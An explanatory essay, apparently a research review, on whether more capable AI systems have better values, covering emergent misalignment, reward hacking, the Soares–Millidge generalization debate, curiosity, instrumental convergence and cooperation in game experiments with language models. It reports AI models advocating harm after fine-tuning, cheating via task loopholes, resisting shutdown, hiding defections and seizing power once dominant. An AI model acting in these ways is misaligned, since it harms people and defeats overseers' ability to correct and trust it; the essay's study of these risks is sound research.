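Lindsey, writing at Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less encouraging. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His post sets out research priorities rather than experimental results, but his team has investigated real incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked people's computers. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized badly. They attribute their successes to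 the quality and variety of the data, and so far there is little evidence that a model's capability matters as much.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers are rapidly adding new RL tasks, and that standard safety data may not generalize to them as well as it did in the past. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (exploit loopholes for a high score) if its RL tasks encouraged it. Any benefit from this mechanism therefore depends on developers updating alignment training as the rest of training changes.

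### How one trait can bring others with it

Bad behavior can spread as well. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code and found that it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice about many subjects and through reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

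Nobody has settled why narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in general. One theory is that it strengthens a villainous character already latent in the model. Another is that the model responds to the intent implied by the training data, and a third is that the cause lies in the training process itself. Narrow training can also improve a model's behavior more broadly. For example, training Sonnet 4 to give advice made it less likely to blackmail.

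Capability training can improve or worsen a model's values, depending on what it rewards. RL tasks that reward honest work might improve a model's conduct elsewhere. If loopholes in the same tasks let the model earn reward by cheating, training could make it more skilled but less trustworthy. A developer who did not notice the loopholes would then produce a negative correlation between capability and good values.

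Emergent misalignment shows no clear tendency to get stronger or weaker as models grow. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets known to cause it, then measured changes in eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The most susceptible model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest, with 70 billion, came second. The rank correlation between size and susceptibility in the published averages is only about −0.12.

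But size is an imperfect measure of capability, and the two newest models were the least susceptible, which could mean that more capable models resist the effect. Domingues and colleagues suspect, however, that their fine-tuning method had less influence on the most resistant model, Qwen3.8-27B, because of its unusual architecture. They also ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

### Whether capabilities or alignment generalize further

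An older dispute concerns what will happen when AI systems become far more capable than today's. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning, so he thinks AI systems will strongly tend toward general competence. Their goals can still vary, and he sees no similarly strong tendency toward what people want. A competent AI also has instrumental reasons to avoid being shut down, which work against any training to accept shutdown.

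Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, which led humans to enjoy food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as a goal. He expects AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which its skills begin to work far outside its training but it stops behaving well.

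The Goodfire essay makes a version of this argument that does not depend on a sudden turn. A model might learn the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with 2. Sooner or later its code will fail or its bridge design will look wrong, and it can track down the error. If a model instead learns to value being nice but also making people dependent on it, those values won't cause such failures. If it reconsiders them, it will judge them by the values it already has. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* allows that a model could want to match its trainers' intentions, but its trainers would first have to instill that desire. This difference between false beliefs and bad values seems real, though it matters less while people can still spot bad values and retrain the model.

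Millidge argues the reverse, that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. He also points to reward models, which developers use in RL to predict what people would approve of. These are often small additions to a much larger model, yet they work fairly well. An AI can also assume that uncertain outcomes are bad when judging them, but it needs to explore an uncertain world to act in it.

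The two sides partly mean different things by alignment. Most of Millidge's arguments are about whether an AI can recognize what people value. Soares accepts that AI can learn to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions, but he worries about what it will pursue. Millidge concedes that he does not fully understand how to instill values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error, and that a strong agent might exploit flaws in its reward model. His arguments give reason to think advanced AI is unlikely to misunderstand human values, but much less reason to think it will act on them.

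Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, criticized the analogy with evolution in 2023. He argued that human abilities grew rapidly because culture let people pass on what they had learned, whereas earlier animals lost most of it when they died. AI developers already train models on accumulated knowledge, so AI could not make a sudden leap in the same way. If he is right, human evolution is not a good reason to expect a leap in AI capability, though one could still come from another source, such as AI systems doing their own research.

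All three views are compatible with a positive correlation between capability and good behavior today. Soares predicted that AI would improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security, and that the correlation would break down among much more capable systems. If Millidge is right, the ability to judge outcomes should keep pace with the ability to produce them, so the correlation is more likely to last. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a sudden break. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

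Comparing how models behave in situations that resemble their training and in situations that do not could provide earlier evidence. If capabilities outrun alignment, the difference in behavior should grow as models become more capable. If Millidge is right, it should stay the same or shrink. The difference was large for Sonnet 4.5 and smaller for Opus 4.5, but their training also differed, so this pair cannot decide the question.

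### The cost of separating goals from intelligence

*Orthogonality is expensive* gives a more general reason why an AI's skills and goals could become hard to separate. An AI could in principle have three separate parts: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a reward function that ranks those results, and a planner that searches for the best action. Someone could then replace the reward function, and the AI would pursue the new goal just as skillfully. But planning every step from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation. Many RL systems need much less because they are trained to go more or less straight from a situation to an action. The resulting habits suit the goal they were trained for and may serve another goal badly. Keeping skills and goals fully separate would also require the AI to learn a great deal that is useless for its present goal, in case it is useful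 for another goal later.

The argument concerns whether a finished AI can switch between goals, which Millidge calls orthogonality at runtime. It leaves open whether someone could build an AI for any given goal, which is closer to what Bostrom claimed. It also doesn't favor good goals, since a specialized paperclip maker would save as much computation as a specialized nurse. But it does suggest that an AI's goals will tend to match the tasks it became skilled at. Millidge describes this as a tradeoff that varies between designs. General-purpose language models presumably need a lot of flexibility because they serve users with very different aims, so their goals may be less closely tied to their skills than those of a system with one job.

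One commenter applied this idea to reinforcement learning. A chatbot learns its skills in friendly conversation, so it should be easy to align with friendly values, while an agent that learns to win long strategic games should be easy to align with seeking power but hard to align with friendly banter. The commenter concluded that alignment is easier now than it will be if developers focus on training agents to plan over long periods. More capable AI could then tend to have worse values, even though skills and goals would be as closely linked as before.

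## Curiosity and the valuing of intelligence itself

Curiosity may link capability and values, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more knowledge. Capable agents of nearly every kind should therefore have curiosity as an instrumental goal, seeking information because it helps with something else. It is much less clear whether they would also tend to value knowledge for its own sake, as a final goal, or whether that would make them safer.

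### What a piece of information is worth

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips has to choose between two machines. Machine A will make 100 paperclips. Machine B will make 180 if it works and none if it is broken, and the AI considers these equally likely. Machine B makes 90 on average, so the AI should choose A. But if the AI could test machine B first, it would use B if it worked and A if it didn't, for an average of 140. The test is therefore worth 40 paperclips to the AI, even though it has no interest in machines for their own sake.

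The test is worth less to an agent that is bad at interpreting the result. An AI that misread the result 30 percent of the time would average 113 paperclips by following the test, so the test would be worth only 13 paperclips to it. More capable agents can also think of better questions and do more with the answers, so they will usually have more reason to investigate. But a very capable agent might not need the test, because it might work out that machine B was broken without it.

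Instrumental curiosity stops when the answer can no longer change a decision. If machine B could make at most 90 paperclips, the AI would choose A whatever the test showed, so the test would be worthless to it. An agent with final curiosity might still want to know the result. Both kinds of agent explore, so watching an agent explore is not enough to show which kind it is. One way to tell them apart is to offer an agent information that cannot help with any of its other goals and see whether it gives something up to get it.

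### Curiosity as a reward

Developers can also reward curiosity directly. Around 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning agent whenever its predictions were wrong, which would draw it to the parts of the world it understood least. But nobody can predict pure noise, so such an agent could watch static forever and keep collecting rewards. Schmidhuber's later designs instead rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, which it never gets better at predicting, or for anything it has already mastered. Other researchers have rewarded agents for reaching situations they have rarely seen.

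In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. using only a reward based on prediction error, with no points from the game, and it still learned to get through part of the first level. A later experiment confirmed that noise is a problem for this kind of reward. Pathak and other researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel at random, which drastically slowed its learning.

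Developers usually add these rewards to help an agent reach some other goal. Rewarding curiosity during training also does not guarantee that the finished agent values knowledge for its own sake. It might just have learned habits of exploration that earned reward. Language models can also pick up curiosity from human text and from the character their developers train them to have. This might be why curiosity kept recurring in the prompts that models wrote for themselves in Stroganov's experiment.

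### Intelligence and curiosity in people

Psychologists usually treat curiosity as part of openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, which also covers imagination and interest in art. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined 368 estimates of the correlation between openness and general mental ability, from about 280,000 people. The average was 0.26 after correcting for the unreliability of the tests. The correlations with narrower traits varied widely.

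| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | People | Chance that someone above the median in ability is above the median in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness overall | 0.26 | 280,446 | 58% |
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 27,990 | 63% |
| Need for cognition (enjoying thinking) | 0.28 | 9,476 | 59% |
| Curiosity | 0.17 | 9,400 | 55% |
| Fantasy | 0.08 | 6,359 | 53% |
| Aesthetics | 0.06 | 13,060 | 52% |

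The percentages follow from the correlations if both traits have a bell-shaped distribution, and they would all be 50 percent if the traits were independent. Stanek and Ones, whose book *Of Anchors & Sails* contains these results, treat a correlation of 0.2 as medium and 0.3 as large. By that standard, interest in ideas has a large correlation with intelligence. But plenty of very intelligent people have little interest in ideas, and the figure for curiosity itself is smaller and comes from only 12 samples.

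Other studies mostly find a positive correlation too, but its size varies. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* lists earlier meta-analyses that put the correlation between openness and intelligence at 0.33, 0.30 and 0.25. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychology studies, found a correlation of only 0.01 for broad openness. It also cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which interest in ideas was the part of openness that correlated most strongly with intelligence, at 0.25, well below Stanek and Ones's 0.40.

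The data do not show that intelligence makes people curious. On average, openness correlated at 0.29 with verbal abilities such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, but only at 0.07 with mathematical ones. One plausible explanation is that curious people read more and so do better on verbal tests. People may also enjoy thinking because they are good at it. The first explanation would apply only to AI systems that choose what to study, and today's models learn mostly from text that developers choose. The human data make a correlation between capability and final curiosity more believable, but they come from one species, whose curiosity evolved.

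### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition among self-improving agents in complex environments systematically favors those that value intelligence for its own sake, meaning agents whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding more of the world. It develops the philosopher Nick Land's idea that under selection, all agents tend toward the drives Bostrom called instrumental. The essay does not claim that intelligence leads to kindness. It grants that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, and that no argument could persuade every possible mind.

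The essay's first premise is that a narrow final goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximizer has to keep its idea of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes. It must also refuse any change to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips, and it must defend itself against rivals without these burdens. Some disadvantage seems likely, but the essay doesn't estimate how large it is. It could be small, because a patient paperclip maximizer could spend centuries gathering resources and hardly think about paperclips until the end.

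The argument also needs competition to last long enough for the handicap to matter. Suppose an agent that values only intelligence grows by 10 percent a year, and a paperclip maximizer by 9 percent because of its extra burdens. If they start out equal, the first agent will be about 2.5 times as large after 100 years and 96 times as large after 500. A small handicap is decisive over centuries of competition, but it could easily make no difference if the competition ends within a decade.

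Next, the essay claims that intelligence is useful almost everywhere, whereas a shell or a claw helps only in some environments, so selection should keep favoring more intelligence. The last premise is that people tend to start valuing means as ends. For example, humans evolved an urge to explore the next valley, and now they map the radiation left over from the early universe. They also wanted status, and some now devote their lives to abstract mathematics.

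The human examples show that a useful drive can grow into a final goal, but the essay calls them weak evidence. People also kept most of their older goals. They are still very interested in food and sex, as the essay acknowledges, and few value intelligence above everything else.

Even if every premise is true, the argument applies only to the survivors of a long struggle among agents that can rewrite themselves. Developers, by contrast, decide which of today's models to keep, mostly according to how useful they are to customers, and customers have little reason to want a model that values its own intelligence above their requests. At most, the argument predicts that capable agents will love intelligence, which is compatible with total indifference to people. When a commenter warned that a self-aware AI might come to value itself above people, the author agreed and said the essay was not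 arguing that peaceful coexistence was likely.

### Objections to the selection argument

One objection is that an agent can value intelligence purely as a means to another goal. A paperclip maximizer can do science, build better computers and keep its options open because all of this will lead to more paperclips. The essay concedes that an agent need not value intelligence for its own sake to pursue it, but argues that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and in unforeseen situations. However, a paperclip maximizer that understood this would have a reason to make its motives more robust, and it could copy its rivals' methods. Resolving the dispute would require knowing how much a narrow goal disadvantages an agent, which nobody has measured.

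Competition might also favor simple agents over intelligent ones. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever. Software agents could copy themselves with very few resources, mutate quickly and steal useful mechanisms from competitors, so huge numbers of fairly simple ones might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a fair point about ants, but it assumes that the intelligent agents already have the advantage.

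Another commenter made the same objection in terms of energy. Thinking uses resources, so selection should remove any intelligence that uses more than it brings in. Greater intelligence has sometimes given access to new resources, as it did for humans, but there may be no more to find once technology reaches its limits. Selection could then favor something like locusts, machines just clever enough to spread through space and consume whatever they find. Others answered that intelligence also brings in resources, and that groups using several levels of intelligence might defeat the locusts. Either outcome seems possible, and which one happens probably depends on how much is left to discover.

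An earlier essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, also argues that an AI burdened with making useless paperclips would eventually lose to one without that burden. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, but it concludes that the goal would give way to survival, with intelligence only as a means. Selection favors whatever survives and spreads, so a further argument is needed to show that it will favor a love of intelligence.

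Competition might also end early, and selection with it, if a single AI with a narrow goal gained a large enough lead to disable all its rivals. The essay calls this the real crux, but argues that the winner would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully foresee. In the comments, the author added that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds without escaping competition. But the need to stay intelligent gives the winner only an instrumental reason to value intelligence. Without competitors, a paperclip maximizer could tolerate some inefficiency, and unlike an empire, it might be able to make exact copies of itself that shared its goal.

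The essay also says that the early winner would have to be clever enough to conquer the world but unable to notice that its goal was an accident of training, which would be an odd combination. A commenter predicted the standard answer, that the AI would notice and not care. Similarly, people know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and very few love their children less because of it.

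Several readers complained that the essay attacks a view nobody holds. One wrote that the difficulty of keeping a goal stable through self-modification is central to the usual case that alignment is hard, and asked who had ever said it took no effort. Another called it trivially false that competition makes all goals equally likely, and said that even strong orthogonality concerns only how hard it would be to design a mind from scratch. These critics are largely right about the published definitions, but some people do hold the view the essay attacks. A sympathetic participant said that people often answer "but orthogonality thesis!" when someone suggests that an AI would adopt complex, interesting goals. One of the critics also agreed, when the author asked, that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence pursuing a valueless goal.

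The essay usefully lists findings that would count against it. One would be that, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimize for intelligence. Researchers could begin to test this in simulations, although a simulation would not show which agents win over centuries.

### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he said that the safest superintelligence would probably be one that was as curious and truthful as possible. His reason, according to Fortune (2023), was that "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and he thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. In a 2026 interview summarized in *xAI's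 Mission*, he still described the company's purpose as understanding the universe.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and might make half of humanity flourish while keeping the other half miserable as a control group. It might also decide that the most efficient way to study people was to dissect a few thousand and simulate the rest.

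An AI could also lose interest in people. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats, learned what they wanted to know and gone back to less pleasant experiments. Schmidhuber's later designs reward an agent only for improving its predictions, so it gains nothing from a subject it has mastered. Instrumental curiosity also ends when more information about people would not change any decision.

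Musk's comparison with the rest of the solar system is also the wrong one, because a superintelligence could use the Earth's matter and energy for many other things. To protect people, it would have to find them more interesting than anything else it could make from the same resources. Alexander suggests intelligent lizard people or a giant particle accelerator as alternatives. Human civilization might compare well, because it keeps producing new things and nobody could fully recover it once it was gone. That gives a curious AI some reason to avoid destroying humanity, but much less reason to let people live as they like.

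Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Developers can reward behavior that looks curious, but many goals would produce that behavior. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore jungles and distant moons during training, then empty the solar system once it had the power, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Another might prefer random noise to people, since noise is more complex by some mathematical definitions. He presented this as an exaggerated example, but the agents that got distracted by a television had a mild version of the same problem. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes that giving an AI the right kind of curiosity would be about as hard as giving it good values and would produce a worse result.

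Alexander pointed out that an AI that follows orders would at least stop when told to, whereas one that cared only about its own curiosity might not. His objections are strongest against curiosity as an AI's only final goal. He thought understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI that also had others.

### When a useful goal becomes a dangerous one

The fear that a curious AI would dissect people assumes that it would pursue knowledge almost regardless of the harm to others. Arguments that AI will seek power rest on a similar assumption. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides instrumental convergence into three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that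 these agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking needs a stronger claim than its leading defenses support. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few would do serious harm to get a lot of it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

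One defense is that AI systems will be misaligned and will therefore seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be a catastrophic threat, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. He doubts that either is likely in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

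This is weak evidence, because a model may not act the way it says it would in a hypothetical situation. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, sometimes misbehaved when Kutasov and colleagues tempted it to. This misbehavior was far less serious than seizing control of the world, but it shows that training on human text does not always produce Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks.

Another defense is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, shutdown comes out best only a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues inferred that such agents would tend to resist shutdown, and conjectured that the agents would gather resources at the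 expense of others.

Thorstad objects that keeping options open does not obviously require disempowering people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even remove options by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had 20 states and there were three others, the best state would be in Dreamland in 20 out of 23 cases. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland, so developers could make AI safe by offering it one. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

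Thorstad's most important objection is that training does not assign values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her, and the fact that someone could swap the two values on paper does not make this luck. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an AI's goals as a random draw, but it shows only that the theorem cannot establish what trained agents will want. It does not rule out that training will produce an AI whose only final goal is to calculate pi, and which would have no scruples to hold it back.

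Much the same applies to curiosity. Medical researchers could learn a lot by infecting people with dangerous diseases without their consent. Most would never consider it because they also care about their patients, and laws and ethics committees restrain the few who might. Only laws and oversight would restrain an AI with the same curiosity but none of the other values, and only while people could still enforce them.

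## Whether more intelligent agents cooperate more

Like curiosity, cooperation is useful for many different goals. Two agents with nothing in common can often both get more of what they want by working together, and Armstrong expects almost any agent to want to be able to cooperate with others of similar ability. More intelligent agents should be better at seeing when cooperation benefits them. If it usually does, they should cooperate more, whether or not they care about anyone else.

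### When cooperation pays

Game theorists study this question with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns an extra point whatever the other player does, so two players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 each.

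Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another one, and that a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects forever. The game lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates expects 2/(1 − p) points. A player who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 3 + p/(1 − p) in all. Cooperating is at least as good if

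2/(1 − p) ≥ 3 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2p, so p must be at least 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues set p at 80 percent, which makes cooperating worth 10 points and defecting worth 7. At 20 percent, cooperating would be worth 2.5 points and defecting 3.25.

A player needs foresight to act on this. A player that cared half as much about each round as the one before would treat an 80 percent chance of another round like a 40 percent chance, and would defect. A more far-sighted player would cooperate even if it were no kinder. This is the simplest reason to expect intelligence and cooperation to go together.

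But foresight can also undermine cooperation. If both players know that round 10 is the last, they know that a defection in it can't be punished, so both should defect. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either, and the same reasoning (called backward induction) applies to every round back to the first. Two players who never thought of this might cooperate throughout and do much better.

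Players also have to be able to see what the others do. If the chance of another round is 80 percent, a player that always defects would average 8.3 points when its partner notices half of its defections, and 12.1 when its partner notices a tenth of them. Defecting scores higher than cooperating once the partner notices fewer than a quarter. An agent that got better at hiding its defections as it became more capable could therefore have less reason to cooperate.

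### When one side can take everything

So far, the worst a player could do was take 3 points in a round. Suppose one player becomes strong enough to seize everything the pair would have produced. With an 80 percent chance of another round, each player expects 10 points from cooperating, so a successful seizure is worth 20. If a failed attempt leaves the stronger player with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent. Greater patience would not make it more cooperative. If the chance of another round were 99 percent, cooperation would be worth 200 points to the stronger player and seizure 400, so the threshold would still be 50 percent.

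The weaker player is safer if it is hard to replace. If a seizure destroyed all but 8 of the 20 points, the stronger player would do better to cooperate. AI systems currently need people to build their chips and run their data centers, so a selfish AI would lose a great deal by getting rid of them. An AI that could do all this work itself would lose much less.

Armstrong remarks in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating if that no longer served its purpose. A positive correlation between capability and cooperation among agents of similar power could therefore reverse once some became far stronger than the rest.

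*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes an experiment on unequal power by the economists James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. The 280 participants played in groups of four, and in some versions each group shared a pool of $120. Every $3 a person took was worth $1 to them, while every $3 left in the pool paid 75 cents to each of the four. In one version everyone could take up to $30. In another, three people chose first and the fourth, the "king", could then take everything that remained. According to Borah, giving one person this power destroyed the cooperation that groups managed under equal rules.

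Borah adapted the game for language models, with four copies of the same model playing for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. When all four had equal power, GPT-5 groups kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in all five runs. When one was king, the pool never lasted that long and survived 3.8 rounds on average. Across 11 models, adding a king reduced the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds by about 73 percent.

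These early collapses were bad for the kings too. If all four players took $15 a round, each would earn $20 a round, or $240 over the 12-round game. A king who grabbed the remaining $75 in the first round would earn only $25. Better planning could therefore make a selfish agent behave well for 11 rounds and wait until the last to grab the money. In the surviving runs that Borah examined, GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly that, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

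### Promise-keeping as a final goal

Bostrom describes how self-interest could lead an agent to adopt a better final goal. An agent may miss out on profitable deals because its partners cannot trust it to keep its promises. It might therefore want to make keeping them a final goal, and let others verify that it has this goal. Two agents that did this before a single prisoner's dilemma could promise to cooperate, believe each other and get 2 points each instead of 1.

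Such a change could outlast the conditions that produced it. An agent that valued keeping its word for its own sake would still keep it after becoming strong enough to get away with breaking it. The agent would also have a reason to resist losing this goal, as agents generally do with their final goals.

But others must be able to check the agent's goals, since otherwise pretending would work just as well and require the agent to give up less. Nobody can yet do this reliably with AI models. The agent must also need the deal, because one that expected to be able to take everything soon would lose more by binding itself than it gained. Bostrom suggests that agents able to modify their own goals openly could use this ability to enforce deals among one another. Such deals might leave out people, whose goals are much harder to verify or change.

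### Cooperation in groups of people

Experiments suggest that intelligence helps people cooperate in repeated games. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos used a test of abstract reasoning to sort participants into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Participants then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas within their own group, with a 75 percent chance of another round. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but as they gained experience, cooperation rose to nearly 100 percent in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

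This looks more like better strategy than greater kindness. If the higher-scoring participants had simply cared more about others, they should have cooperated more from the start, but they did not. The difference also disappeared when another round was less likely. When the economists instead grouped people by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups cooperated more, but only for a while.

Garett Jones's *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008) found a similar pattern across universities by combining repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Jones controlled for several differences between the experiments, but universities with high scores may also have richer students, or students who are more likely to meet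 again after the experiment. The pattern also may not hold among students at the same university. The sorted groups are better evidence because their members came from the same pool and played under the same rules.

### Intelligence and crime

People who commit crimes score lower on intelligence tests on average, and a typical estimate of the gap is about 8 IQ points. In *Intelligence and Delinquency* (1977), the sociologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Hindelang argued that IQ predicted delinquency at least as well as social class did.

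One possible explanation is that intelligent offenders are better at avoiding arrest. The psychologists Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this in 1988 by comparing young offenders in New Zealand who were known to the police with others who admitted similar offenses but were not. The two groups had similar IQ scores, and both scored lower than young people who had not offended. So detection probably does not explain the whole gap, at least among teenagers.

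Other confounders are harder to rule out. Poverty and lead exposure can each lower a child's test scores and make crime more likely. Hirschi and Hindelang thought that low IQ led to delinquency mainly by causing trouble at school. People who do well at school also have better legal ways to make money and more to lose from a conviction, so obeying the law is a better strategy for them even if they are no kinder.

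These explanations depend on schools, jobs and prisons, so there is little reason to think they would apply to AI. Ordinary crime is also a poor guide to harm that requires great skill and intelligence, such as complicated fraud.

### Language models in one-off games

Two 2025 studies suggested that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a public goods game. Four players each had 100 points and could keep them or contribute them to a project, which doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four. A contributor therefore got back only 50 of its 100 points, although the group earned the most if everyone contributed. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials per model and compared models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before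 answering.

| Developer | Contributed without extended reasoning | Contributed with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96% (GPT-4o) | 20% (o1) |
| Google | 100% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23% (V3) | 0% (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93% (the same model) |

Most of these pairs consist of two different models, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Only the Anthropic pair is a single model with reasoning switched off and on, and its behavior changed very little. But Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning in steps, and with 15 steps its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in at least one trial they included protecting its own self-interest.

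Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds, without telling the models how many there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, reasoning helped o1 earn more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a longer public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no extended reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

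In their results for o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributions instead rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, so this increase might be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more reasoning always means less cooperation.

By 2026 the difference between reasoning and other models had largely disappeared in one-off games, because nearly all of them defected. Tewolde and colleagues found this in four games, among both large and small models. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, though not always out of generosity, since it sometimes identified one choice as better and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

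These results don't show that newer models have selfish final goals. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points, so a model that defected in a one-off game was following instructions. The two 2025 studies gave the models no goal, but a model could have treated the game as a textbook problem whose correct answer was to defect, and no real person lost anything when it defected.

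*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also found that eight of nine models nearly always defected in a single prisoner's dilemma. But when the models were given a score for how similar the other player was to them, six models went from always defecting at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. Cooperating makes sense even for a selfish player if the other player is certain to make the same choice, because each then gets 2 points for cooperating and only 1 for defecting.

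### Repeated games and the last round

The same models cooperate much more when cooperation pays. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models obtained 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation in one-off games, 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly, and 80 percent when players could sign contracts to pay each other for certain actions. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by their own payoffs. That is what the theory predicts of capable agents that cooperate as a means to an end.

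de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared three older models without extended reasoning with three newer reasoning models. Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner. The newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with a generous partner and 18 percent of the time with an extortionate one. Their overall averages were between 52 and 57 percent, similar to the older models' 43 to 57 percent. Newer models had become better at choosing when to cooperate, without becoming much more or less cooperative overall.

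A further test suggests that some of the older models' choices were just mistakes. de Melo and colleagues had the models play a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever its partner does. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60 percent of the time. The two sets of models also differ in size and training, so the improvement may not come from reasoning alone.

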